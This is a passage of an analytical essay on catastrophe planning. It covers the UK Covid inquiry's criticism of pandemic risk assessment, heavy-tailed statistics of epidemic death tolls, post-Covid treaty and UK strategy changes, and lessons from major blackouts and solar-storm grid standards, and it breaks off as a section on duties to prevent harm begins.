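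Hancock told the inquiry that the failure was one of "doctrine", because the government had assumed that large numbers of people would inevitably fall ill. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, agreed that officials had thought too little about stopping a pandemic, but he also wanted a practical plan for when everything else had failed. Whitty is surely right that a plan should cover failure, but the influenza plan started from the assumption that prevention had failed.

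Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but only inconsistently for preventing them. He repeated the point twice in 2014 and later told the inquiry that he had begun to sound "like a broken record".

The neglect of knock-on effects was most obvious in the lockdowns. The British economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, and no risk assessment had considered what would happen if the government ordered people to stay at home. In July 2019, eight months before the first lockdown, Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, had written that the method didn't properly capture how one risk can amplify another. The head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments, agreed to look into it.

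The 2019 influenza scenario had only a short section on vulnerability. Government guidance on vulnerable people focused on groups such as children, pregnant women and people with limited mobility. It contained little about poverty or the general health of the population, although both affected who died. Scotland produced its own risk assessment in 2018, but mainly by replacing the British population figures with Scottish ones.

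Hallett was also not satisfied that a national contingency plan for SARS had ever existed. Risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly stated that the health department had one. When she asked for it, she received only a public health agency's interim plan from 2003 and a later internal document about MERS, a related disease.

### Was Covid-19 a "black swan"?

Hallett rejected the defence, made to the inquiry by several witnesses and government departments, that Covid-19 had been a black swan. The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularised this term for a catastrophe so far outside experience that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. SARS and MERS were both coronaviruses that had appeared in the 20 years before Covid-19, and another coronavirus that spread more easily was foreseeable.

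Planning looks easier in hindsight than it was. Experts throughout the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest threat, and Hallett accepts that it was rational to plan for both an influenza pandemic and a smaller outbreak like SARS. She criticises officials for leaving out every other scenario. That seems fair, because it took very little imagination to combine the two they had into a new coronavirus that spread worldwide.

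Britain had planned for a pandemic larger than Covid-19, which killed more than 200,000 people there, about a quarter of the number in the influenza scenario. But it had planned for a different kind of pandemic, with the wrong equipment and no intention of containing the disease.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, gave the officials' best reply. She said nobody can plan for everything, so the system used a good assessment to identify useful capabilities and relied on adapting them quickly. She also said that writing several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources, and that her unit "did not realistically have the capacity".

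The reply has some merit, because every scenario creates work for hospitals, councils and emergency services. But assessing a scenario takes much less work than preparing for it. The 2016 assessment described its "off the scale" pandemic in a few sentences, and could have used a few more pages to examine which existing plans would fail against a disease unlike influenza. Hammond's approach also relied on adapting existing capabilities, and Britain had no large testing and tracing system to adapt.

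The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the national assessment for the government in 2021, recommended a range of scenarios for each risk and less emphasis on likelihood. Hallett endorsed both ideas. In 2010, after the swine flu pandemic, Deirdre Hine had reported unease about the single worst case because people tended to read it as a prediction.

### Why an average epidemic is a poor guide

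Planners who consider a wider range of scenarios still have to decide how severe the worst one should be. The history of epidemics might help them decide, but it is hard to infer a limit from past death tolls because their distribution has a heavy, or "fat", tail. Estimates of future warming may have one too.

Past epidemics don't give a good idea of how deadly a future one could be, because the largest death tolls are so far above the typical one. Human height has a thinner tail, so a tailor who had measured 1,000 adults would have a good idea of the tallest customer likely to walk in. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of Covid-19. The median death toll was 76,000. The largest, from the Black Death, was 137.5 million on the paper's central estimate,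 about 1,800 times the median and nearly 40% of all the deaths in the collection.

The simplest heavy tail is a power law, in which the chance of an epidemic killing at least x people is

P(X ≥ x) = C × x^(−α)

where C is a constant and α sets how quickly the chance falls. Multiplying the death toll by ten always divides the chance by 10^α, however large the epidemic was to begin with. If α is 2, an epidemic ten times as deadly is a hundredth as likely. If α is 0.5, it is about a third as likely. When α is 1 or less, the mathematical average is infinite: as more epidemics enter the record, an occasional giant keeps pulling the average up and it never settles.

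### What the two studies did

Cirillo and Taleb used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that concentrates on the largest observations. Dutch engineers have used it to decide how high to build dykes. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and found a tail exponent (α) of about 0.6, which implies an infinite average death toll.

That can't be literally true, since no disease can kill more people than there are. They therefore transformed each death toll Y before fitting the curve:

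φ(Y) = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

Here L is the smallest death toll they considered and H is the world population, then 7.7 billion. The formula barely changes the tolls of ordinary epidemics, but φ(Y) goes to infinity as Y approaches H. They could therefore fit a curve with no upper limit to the transformed tolls, then convert the result back to deaths. This gave an average toll of 20.1 million for epidemics above the threshold, compared with a plain average of 13.9 million in the data.

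Historical death tolls are unreliable, so they also repeated the analysis 10,000 times with every figure changed at random by up to 20%, and another 10,000 times with up to seven epidemics removed. The tail stayed heavy, but 20% is modest given how widely estimates of the 1918 death toll differ.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) measured the share of humanity that each epidemic killed per year, dividing its deaths by the world population and by its length in years. Their record has 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, with death tolls for 182 of them. They stopped in 1945 and left out epidemics that vaccines or treatments had ended, because they wanted to know how diseases behave without medical intervention.

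Their α was 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is about a fifth as likely. They assumed that this pattern stays the same over time but let the number of epidemics vary, since it had changed ninefold over the period. At the rate of outbreaks from 2000 to 2019, a pandemic as intense as that of 1918 would occur about once every 400 years, compared with once every 91 years at the rate around 1918. They consider it possible that new diseases will emerge three times as often in the coming decades, which would make the interval 127 years.

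The best-known result is a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic similar to Covid-19 in one's lifetime. The figure assumes a pandemic eight times as intense as the recorded one, to allow for the deaths that lockdowns and other measures prevented. Marani and colleagues estimate an average interval of 209 years between such pandemics and take a lifetime as 100 years, so the chance is 1 − (1 − 1/209)^100, or 0.38. For the recorded intensity of Covid-19, they estimate an interval of 59 years, and the same formula gives 82%.

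### How far the answer depends on the curve

The mathematician Álvaro Corral (2020) reanalysed Cirillo and Taleb's data in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* and found that a log-normal curve could fit them as well as a power law. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve. This distribution allows for enormous epidemics, but its tail eventually falls faster than a power law's, and its average is finite.

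When Corral ran Cirillo and Taleb's tests on 72 artificial epidemics generated from a log-normal curve, the results looked the same as for the real ones. He also found that α kept rising as he restricted the data to larger epidemics, which is what a log-normal curve would produce. For the 21 largest epidemics, with more than about 350,000 deaths each, the data weren't enough to distinguish between the two curves.

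The table uses the published parameters to show how much this matters. It gives the chance that an epidemic that kills at least 20 million people, the highest of the common estimates for Covid-19, goes on to kill at least 800 million, about a tenth of humanity.

| Curve | Chance of reaching 800 million deaths |
|---|---|
| Power law, as Corral fitted it to epidemics above 33,000 deaths | 1 in 4 |
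| Cirillo and Taleb's central estimate | 1 in 10 |
| Cirillo and Taleb's estimate, allowing for its margin of error | between 1 in 4 and 1 in 450 |
| Corral's log-normal curve | 1 in 15 |
| A thin-tailed (exponential) curve with the average of the 25 largest epidemics | less than 1 in a trillion trillion |

A planner can safely reject the thin-tailed curve, which would make the Black Death all but impossible. The disputed choice between a power law and a log-normal curve matters less, because their estimates differ by much less than the margin of error within either method. That margin is wide because only a handful of epidemics have been large enough to inform the estimates.

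If Marani and colleagues' curve continues beyond their data, a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity within one year would happen about every 3,100 years, a chance of roughly 3% per century. If the same deaths were spread over three years, the chance would be about 7% per century. But these estimates extend the curve to an intensity up to 17 times that of the 1918 pandemic, the most extreme event in their record. In an April 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues went further and estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population would recur in less than 12,000 years. The main text of the published paper omits this estimate.

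Simple counting gives a similar answer. Cirillo and Taleb's central estimates are that the Black Death killed 35% of humanity and the sixth-century plague of Justinian killed 29%. These are high, since other sources put the Black Death nearer 20%, but even their lower estimates of 19% and 12% pass the 10% threshold. Two such events in 2,450 years is a rate of about 8% per century, with a 95% interval from 1% to roughly 25%.

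Both were outbreaks of plague, which antibiotics can now cure, in societies that didn't know what caused it. That suggests the modern risk is lower. But people now live closer together, and an infected passenger can cross the world in a day. Marani and colleagues give a narrow range for their 400-year interval, from 332 to 489 years, but it accounts only for errors in the historical figures, not for the possibility that the curve is the wrong shape or that epidemics from the age of sail are a poor model for today's.

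Cirillo and Taleb conclude that governments should base precautions on the extremes and never on epidemiological models, which simulate how a disease spreads. Basing precautions on the extremes is good advice, but ruling out the models goes too far. Unlike a dyke builder, who needs to know little more than a height, a health ministry also has to know how a disease spreads, whom it kills and what might stop it, and no fitted curve contains that information.

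### Diseases that somebody designed

These data do not cover engineered pathogens. The historical epidemics came from diseases that evolved naturally, and evolution favours those that spread, whether or not they kill. Someone designing a weapon could look for a combination that is rare in nature, such as a long infectious period without symptoms followed by a high death rate. An attacker could also release the pathogen in many cities at once, or choose a strain that resists existing drugs.

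Marani and colleagues' method assumes that the pattern of epidemic intensities has stayed the same since 1600. That assumption would fail if diseases began to come from a new source, such as deliberate attacks. The number of attacks would depend on who had the skill and motive to carry them out, which cannot be estimated from past outbreaks of plague or cholera. The 3% risk per century from engineered pandemics that Shulman and Thornley took from Ord is therefore a judgement, and more records of past epidemics could not correct it.

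### What changed after Covid-19

The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it is not yet in force because states can't sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous microbes and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies make from them.

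Negotiators have not finished the PABS annex to the Pandemic Agreement. In September they were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). The draft definition covered any pathogen that could keep spreading among people and cause a pandemic emergency, the higher alert level that states added in 2024. It did not distinguish a repeat of Covid-19 from something 40 times as deadly. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May* (2026) reports that in November negotiators aimed to have the text ready for the Assembly in May 2027.

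Sharing a pathogen's genetic sequence faster would help against a pandemic of any size, since vaccine developers need it first. But governments might not keep sending vaccines abroad while a tenth of their own citizens were dying.

Britain's 2022 national assessment, part of which appears in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (2024), replaced the pandemic influenza scenario with a generic pandemic that any new pathogen could cause. It kept the smaller outbreak scenario, with up to 2,000 cases, which officials still assume they would contain. But it now states that a failure of containment would lead to an epidemic or a pandemic, a connection missing from earlier assessments.

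Officials also drew up variations on the main scenario, which are described in a health department paper of November 2022 included in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Planning Scenarios for a Future Pandemic or Emerging Infectious Disease Outbreak* (2023). The paper gives a death toll only for the main scenario, but tolls for the others can be calculated from its assumptions and a population of about 67 million.

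| Scenario, without countermeasures | People who fall ill | Share of them who die | Deaths in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable worst case | 50% | 2.5% | 840,000 |
| New enterovirus | 25% | 1.5% | about 250,000 |
| New coronavirus, as deadly as Covid-19 | 60% | 3% | about 1.2 million |
| New coronavirus, as deadly as MERS | 60% | 35% | about 14 million |

The figure in the last row is about a fifth of the population, so British officials had written down assumptions that imply a catastrophe twice as severe as the 10% threshold. The combination is speculative, because the variation gives MERS, which has never spread easily between people, the transmissibility of a later Covid-19 strain. More awkwardly, the reasonable worst case is milder than the paper's own figures for an unchecked virus like Covid-19. The paper describes the variations as significant risks that "do not meet the bar"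 to be the main scenario.

The government tested its plans in Exercise Pegasus, Britain's largest pandemic simulation, over three days in September and October 2025. Thousands of people took part, and the exercise covered the emergence of the disease, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit its harm. According to a ministerial statement, the imaginary disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The government planned a further phase on recovery for summer 2026, and a minister promised a report on the findings this winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

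The choice of disease was an improvement because it made participants deal with something other than influenza or a coronavirus. If the exercise used the assumptions in the 2022 paper, it involved roughly as many deaths as Covid-19 but about twice as many hospital patients as the reasonable worst case, with young children among the worst affected. That would severely test hospitals, but it would not test how a country copes with losing a large share of its people.

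The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, published in March 2026, replaced the 2011 influenza strategy. It covers diseases spread through the air, by mouth, by touch, through blood or sex, and by insects and other carriers. Its measures include mass testing and contact tracing, larger stocks of laboratory supplies, and a draft law with ready-made powers for different pathogens, according to the trade magazine National Health Executive. These respond directly to Hallett's findings. The government describes the part for England, which runs to 2030, as a strategy for building readiness rather than a plan for responding to a pandemic.

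The strategy still relies on a single worst case for the size of a pandemic. Its opening part, the UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), gives the 840,000 deaths and no worse scenario. It has one sentence on the rising risk of pandemics "with unnatural origin". The Department of Health and Social Care told a parliamentary committee that planners prepare to respond "up to and including" the reasonable worst case. The Cabinet Office explains that this scenario uses a respiratory disease because of the pandemics that have emerged since 1900, so the last century or so still shapes what officials prepare for.

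In Britain's worst-case scenario, 1.25% of people die. The same death rate worldwide would kill about 100 million people, an eighth of the deaths in a global catastrophe. Neither Britain's strategy nor the draft annex to the Pandemic Agreement sets out what to do in a pandemic that kills eight times as many.

Some of the new capabilities, such as laboratories that can process a million tests a day and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, would still be useful in a much worse pandemic because they don't depend on how deadly the disease is. Other parts of the plan depend on people continuing to go to work. The reasonable worst case assumes that illness keeps an average of 20% of staff at home in the peak weeks. If the disease killed a third of its patients, many healthy people would stay at home too, including some who run the water supply, food depots and power stations, and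 no pandemic in modern Britain has shown how many.

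## How well do power failures guide planning for a much longer one?

Planners have many more blackouts than pandemics to learn from. On 31 July 2012, about 620 million people in India lost power, nearly 9% of the world's population, but most had it back within a day. Hurricane Maria cut power to about 3.3 million people in Puerto Rico in September 2017, but it wrecked much of the grid, and the last households waited nearly 11 months. No blackout has been both as widespread as India's and as long as Puerto Rico's. Whether past blackouts can help planners prepare for one like that depends on why most are short.

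### How a grid fails and restarts

Grids store very little electricity, so generators have to match demand from second to second. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down, and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 or 60 cycles per second. Operators also have to control the voltage. This depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in every cycle without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

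Protective relays disconnect a line or generator when its current, voltage or frequency passes a set limit. This protects the equipment but shifts its load to other lines and generators, whose relays may then disconnect them too. Such a cascade can black out a whole region in minutes. But the relays usually prevent damage to the equipment, which is the main reason most blackouts end within hours or days.

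Engineers call restarting a dead grid a black start. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls, so operators begin with a few that can start without outside power, such as hydroelectric plants. These send power along a line to a larger station, and operators then reconnect customers in small blocks. Too large a block would lower the frequency, and a long line with few customers could push the voltage dangerously high. Operators build several of these separately powered areas, called islands, then match their frequencies and join them.

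After the Spanish blackout of 2025, operators had eight electrical islands (separately powered sections of the grid) running within three hours, although some first attempts failed and some lines kept disconnecting, according to Power Peak Digest. They also used connections with France and Morocco, according to ACER, the EU energy regulators' agency. They would not have had this help if the blackout had reached those countries too.

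### What could keep a grid down for months

A black start requires working equipment. Transformers, which change the voltage between one part of the grid and another, are especially hard to replace. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order. In 2024 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the wait for a large one at 80 to 210 weeks. Spares can greatly shorten the wait. In a 2012 trial, American engineers moved three emergency transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them working in less than a week. But no utility keeps enough spares to replace hundreds at once.

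Fuel is the next problem. Hospitals and water companies have backup generators, but refilling them takes pumps, lorries and payment systems that also need electricity. Communications may fail even sooner. GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, a study by the mobile industry's association, describes how operators in Portugal raced to keep their networks running until the grid returned in 2025. Masts without backup power failed at once, and others drained their batteries as customers made more calls. Grid engineers also rely on communications to coordinate a restart.

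In a long failure, these problems keep one another from being repaired. A gas-fired power station needs gas, the pipeline's compressors may need electricity, and the crews repairing either need fuel and phones. A short blackout doesn't reveal this dependence because batteries and full tanks last through it. Once they run out, help has to come from somewhere that still has power, which may be far away if the failure is wide enough.

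### North America in 2003

On 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees within about 40 minutes. Their owner, FirstEnergy, had let the trees grow too tall. A software fault had disabled the alarms in its control room, so operators didn't realise how serious the problem was. The power from the failed lines shifted to other lines until a critical one disconnected just after 4 p.m. Within roughly seven minutes, more than 500 generating units had shut down and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. Parts of the United States had no power for up to four days.

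The two governments' investigators found several causes that had also contributed to earlier blackouts, including overgrown trees and poorly trained operators. The industry's reliability rules were voluntary. The investigators' first recommendation was to make them mandatory, with penalties, and in 2005 Congress passed a law to do this. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) now writes and enforces the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The first 83 became mandatory in 2007.

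The best evidence that a smaller disaster can improve preparations for a larger one is that trimmed trees and trained operators reduce the chance of any cascading failure. But the investigators studied a largely intact grid, so their recommendations would be much less useful to a country whose transformers had burned out.

### Texas in 2011 and 2021

Texas had a similar but smaller power failure before its worst one. In February 2011, freezing weather disabled power stations and forced rolling blackouts on about 3 million customers. FERC and NERC investigated and advised owners to protect their plants against the cold, but the advice was voluntary. They noted that the state's regulator had given similar advice after a freeze in 1989, and that many owners had let the precautions lapse because nobody required them.

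A longer and colder storm arrived in February 2021. The grid operator cut off as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand, the largest deliberate cut in American history. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, and at least 210 died, many from the cold. According to FERC and NERC's second investigation, about four-fifths of the generator failures caused by freezing happened at temperatures the plants were supposed to withstand, so the owners' stated design limits had been falsely reassuring.

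The storm also showed how failures can make one another worse. Gas wells and processing plants froze, which left power stations short of fuel. The owners of some gas facilities had never registered them as critical, so utilities then disconnected them along with other customers, which reduced the gas supply further.

Texas came close to a total blackout. The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 cycles per second for more than four minutes, and after nine minutes generators would have started to disconnect automatically. The operator would then have needed a black start, to restart the grid without outside power, but more than half of the generators it had reserved for this had failed or run at reduced output at some point during the storm. The same storm could have shut down the grid and disabled the generators needed to restart it. This lesson applies directly to a longer failure, and planners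 can check other grids for the same weakness.

### Spain and Portugal in 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. A panel of 49 experts, mostly from grid companies and regulators, investigated for almost a year. It concluded that this was the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

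The trouble started shortly after noon with two oscillations, or swings in power flow. Spanish operators reduced exports to France and connected 11 more transmission lines. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) explains that these steps calmed the oscillations but worsened the overvoltage, because lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, which raises voltage.

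Most renewable plants in Spain ran at a "fixed power factor", meaning that the reactive power they absorbed rose and fell with their output, regardless of voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that at a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars of reactive power for each megawatt of output. In the last minute before the blackout, the output of large plants fell by about 500 megawatts, so they absorbed about 100 megavars less while the voltage was already rising.

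| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

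Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage at the next plant. The three large losses came to about 2,000 megawatts, or 8% of the 25,638 megawatts of Spanish demand that Digital Substation, an engineering publication, reported. The automatic defences then disconnected customers, the standard remedy for falling frequency, but doing so can't lower a high voltage and may raise it further.

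The panel's spokespeople told journalists that voltage control had not been mandatory because overvoltage had never caused an incident, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). They were acknowledging that the rules depended on precedent. Yet Spain had for years required many renewable plants to be capable of voltage control without using that capability, according to EPRI (2025), the American power industry's research institute.

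Albustami and Taha conclude that nobody could have predicted the exact sequence, but that the weaknesses behind it were visible beforehand. For example, Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, while Portugal's limit was 420, and this left Spanish plants little margin before their relays disconnected them. Their simulations flagged the dangerous drop in output before the cascade began. They had the advantage of knowing what kind of failure to look for, and their method also flagged 45 of 73 other possible events. Still, an operator who had never seen such a blackout could have asked the general question of whether one more disturbance would push plants past their limits.

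Recovery from the 2025 blackout in Spain went well. Every Spanish substation had power by 4 a.m. the next day, and by 7 a.m. 99.95% of demand was back, according to the grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025). The panel recommended more black-start tests and at least 24 hours of backup power for telecommunications. Those measures would cover a repeat, since the grid took about 16 hours to restore, but 24 hours of backup power is little help in a failure that lasts weeks.

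### What blackout statistics leave out

Blackout sizes, like the death tolls of epidemics, have a heavy tail. Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and colleagues examined 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 and found that a power law fitted the larger ones. Depending on the data and the method, published fits imply that blackouts at least ten times a given large size are between a half and a tenth as likely as blackouts of at least that size. Large blackouts are therefore much more common than they would be if lines failed independently.

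Carreras and Dobson's explanation is that grids drift towards the edge of failure. Growing demand uses up the spare capacity, a blackout prompts upgrades, and demand then catches up again. Their simulations also suggest that preventing small blackouts can make large ones more likely. The theory is plausible, but other processes can produce similar curves, and 15 years of records contain very few of the largest blackouts.

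These studies usually measure how much power or how many customers were lost. Even a perfect fit to those data would not show how long people will wait for power to return, which is the most important quantity.

| Failure | People without power | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec, 1989 | 6 million | About 9 hours for most |
| North America, 2003 | 50 million | Up to 4 days in the United States |
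| India, 2012 | 620 million | Less than a day for most |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 3.3 million | Up to 11 months |
| Texas, 2021 | 4.5 million | Up to 4 days |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | More than 50 million | About 16 hours |

The smallest failure in the table lasted longest because the hurricane destroyed equipment. Kancherla and Dobson (2018) found that repair times for individual transmission lines also have a heavy tail. But utilities made those repairs with crews, fuel and spare parts from a working economy. The repair records can't show how long repairs would take if many lines needed the same few spares, or if crews had no fuel.

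### A benchmark for solar storms

A solar storm might cause a long power failure across a continent. Charged particles from the Sun disturb the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field induces a voltage along the ground. That voltage drives a nearly steady current through long power lines and the transformers at their ends. The transformers then absorb much more reactive power than usual and can overheat.

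These two effects would lead to very different emergencies. If the voltage collapsed quickly, the relays might save the transformers, and operators could restart the grid within days. In 1989 a storm blacked out Quebec in about 90 seconds, and most customers had power again nine hours later. If the grid stayed up while hundreds of transformers overheated, replacing them all could take years. John Kappenman, an engineer who studied these storms for the US government, estimated in 2010 that an extreme storm might put more than 300 large American transformers at risk. But NERC concluded in 2012 that voltage collapse was the most likely worst-case outcome. This is the most important disagreement in the field, because losing that many transformers could be a national catastrophe.

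American grid planners must now test their networks against a benchmark storm. NERC's *Benchmark Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Description* (2016) sets the peak electric field for each region as

E = 8 × α × β volts per kilometre

where α adjusts for distance from the magnetic pole and β for how well the local rock conducts electricity. Both are 1 in the reference case, which has the rock of Quebec and a magnetic latitude of 60 degrees. Near New York City, the standard's formula makes α about 0.4, so planners start from 3.2 volts per kilometre before adjusting for the rock.

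NERC intended the benchmark to represent a storm that happens about once in 100 years. It had to estimate the strength of such a storm from 21 years of magnetic measurements, taken in northern Europe between 1993 and 2013. It averaged the readings over squares 500 kilometres wide because it wanted a storm that would threaten a whole network instead of one small area. Extrapolating the averages to a century gave 3 to 8 volts per kilometre, and NERC chose the top of that range.

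A 1-in-100-year benchmark leaves out rarer, more severe storms. NERC cites estimates, based on an index of storm strength that goes back further, that a storm like the one in 1989 occurs once in 30 to 100 years, and one like the Carrington event of 1859, the most intense on record, once in 70 to 600 years. NERC concludes that the 1859 storm was probably rarer than 1 in 100 years, so the benchmark is probably milder by design. If the risk stays at 1% a year, a transformer in service for 40 years has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of being exposed to a storm worse than the benchmark.

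NERC defends the interval as conservative because engineers design lines for the worst wind and ice in 50 years. But an ice storm usually hits one region, so crews from elsewhere come to help. A solar storm could damage grids across North America on the same night. Two equally rare hazards can therefore differ greatly in how long their damage lasts.

### Is the benchmark too mild?

Rivera and Backhaus (2015), reviewers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reanalysed the European data in *Review of the GMD Benchmark Event in TPL-007-1*. They object that NERC counted every ten-second reading as a separate event, although readings within two minutes of each other are closely related. This made extreme fields look rarer than they are. Their estimate for single stations averaged 13.2 volts per kilometre, with a range from 8.4 to 16.6. A field of that average strength would drive 65% more current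 through the same network than the benchmark field would.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because single stations record local peaks that NERC had averaged out. But NERC's own analysis is less certain than its quoted upper limit of 5.77 volts per kilometre implies, since four statistical fits gave limits between 5.6 and 12.3. The two highest limits came from methods that use only each year's largest reading, so they rest on just 21 numbers.

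Rivera and Backhaus also found that the strongest storms seem to peak farther south than the formula assumes, at about New York's magnetic latitude. This could be the most serious flaw, because the formula greatly reduces its estimate for places at that latitude. But the evidence is thin, because each of the two strongest categories contained only one storm.

David Roodman, a researcher then advising the charity evaluator GiveWell, told FERC that no single scenario could prove that a grid was robust. He said that milder storms had damaged transformers, and warned that a short list of tests could create a false sense of security. Mark Lauby of NERC replied that averaging reflected how the currents caused by these storms build up across a network. Hallett later criticised British pandemic planning for much the same reason as Roodman had given.

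FERC (2016) approved the standard but ordered NERC to revise the benchmark so that it didn't rely only on averaged readings. NERC responded by adding a second test for local peaks. An early draft of this test used 17 volts per kilometre, according to the minutes of a March meeting. NERC (2017) gives that figure as the 1-in-100-year peak at single stations. Power Magazine's *FERC Proposes to Approve Revised GMD Reliability Standard* reports that the version FERC proposed to approve in 2018 used 12 volts per kilometre. The objectors had won a real concession, though the averaged benchmark of 8 volts per kilometre stayed in place.

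Critics wanted utilities to install protective equipment as well as carry out studies. Popik, Baker and Harris (2020), in *Electric Reliability Standards for Solar Geomagnetic Disturbances*, argue that an optimistic benchmark lets utilities pass without installing any protection. Their campaign group, Resilient Societies (2017), knew of only one American transformer, in Wisconsin, with a device to protect it from the currents that solar storms cause. The group has a cause to promote, but its point about incentives is sound, because the standard doesn't oblige a network's owner to buy anything if the network passes the test.

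The geomagnetic storm of May 2024 was the largest in over two decades. The North American grid stayed stable, although some equipment disconnected, according to *Transmission System Planned Performance For Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* by Texas RE, the state's reliability body. NERC's *May 2024 GMD Event Review Plan* (2024) proposed checking the benchmark against measurements from the storm. This is a good use of a smaller disaster because engineers can compare measured currents and temperatures with their models. But the storm was weaker than the one in 1989, so it did not test the extreme case. The current standard, which requires planners to repeat their assessments at least every five years, remained in force in May 2026 with no changes planned, according to PolicyRisk's *Power Grid Braces for Solar Storms in Routine Data Extension* (2026).

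### Which agency was responsible?

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere would also create an electromagnetic pulse. Part of the pulse would drive currents through power lines much as a solar storm does, and another part could damage electronics directly. American officials had worried about this for decades, and a commission set up by Congress had made detailed recommendations in 2008.

In March 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Department of Homeland Security had still not clearly defined who in the department was responsible for electromagnetic risks. Different offices had started projects with limited knowledge of one another's work. The auditors also found that the department had missed chances to collect information on the threat and on which parts of the grid mattered most.

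The officials had recognised the hazard, and several were working on it, but nobody was responsible for coordinating the work. Coordination is especially difficult for an electromagnetic event, because the weapon is a military matter, the Commerce Department forecasts space weather, and private companies own most of the transformers. An ordinary blackout rarely exposes this gap, since the local utility is clearly responsible for restoring power.

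### Planning for weeks without power

In *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* (2018), the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of senior executives and officials who advise the US president, examined an outage "beyond modern experience". It would strike with little or no warning, affect tens of millions of people across several states, and last for weeks or months because of physical damage. It would disrupt water, communications, transport, health care and banking at the same time.

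The council concluded that existing plans and resources would not be enough. American utilities recover from hurricanes by borrowing crews and equipment from one another, and this outage would use up everything they could lend. The council therefore asked the government to set a design basis for a catastrophic outage, so that hospitals, water companies and cities would know how long an outage to prepare for. It also proposed local enclaves, where essential services would share a reliable power supply, and regional exercises to find out which sectors relied on the same fuel or generators.

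These proposals address the right problem because they start from the length of the outage instead of its cause. A town that can keep its water running for a month will benefit whether a storm, an attack or a software fault causes the grid to fail. The weakness is that the council could recommend a design basis but not impose one, and a company may never recover the cost of each extra week of preparation.

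Britain treats a national power outage as a whole-system emergency. The energy department would work with the National Energy System Operator to restore power, while other ministries dealt with the effects on their own sectors, according to a UK government update (2025) on the Covid-19 inquiry's recommendations. The Cabinet Office would coordinate the response and has been mapping how one failure would lead to others. Its operational plans are internal, so outsiders can't tell how long an outage they cover.

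Under a published target, the system operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours, and all demand across Great Britain within five days, by 31 December 2026. Spain and Portugal would have met both limits easily after their 2025 blackout. The target makes sense only for a mostly undamaged grid, since nobody could replace dozens of large transformers in five days. In 2022 *The Guardian* reported that British officials had rehearsed for outages of up to seven days under a plan called Programme Yarrow.

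A week is a reasonable planning standard for the blackouts that Europe has had. Planning for a week would also test black-start stations, radios and fuel deliveries, all of which a longer failure would need. It wouldn't show how to ration transformers between regions, keep treating water after the chemicals ran out, or pay workers for a month without banks. The government and the Royal Academy of Engineering are piloting a different approach that starts from what the country can do and checks that against a wider range of scenarios. If that range includes a month without power, officials could find out which services would fail first in time to buy the pumps and spare parts.

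## Who has a duty to prevent a harm that has never happened?

A very large volcanic eruption is a hard test for theories about who has a duty to act, because no one is obviously responsible for responding to it. Nobody causes an eruption, it could ruin harvests on several continents, and no single state could feed everyone who went hungry. By contrast, if British officials found that a city's water pumps would fail in the second week of a blackout, they would know which company had to fix them.

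### Four grounds for a duty

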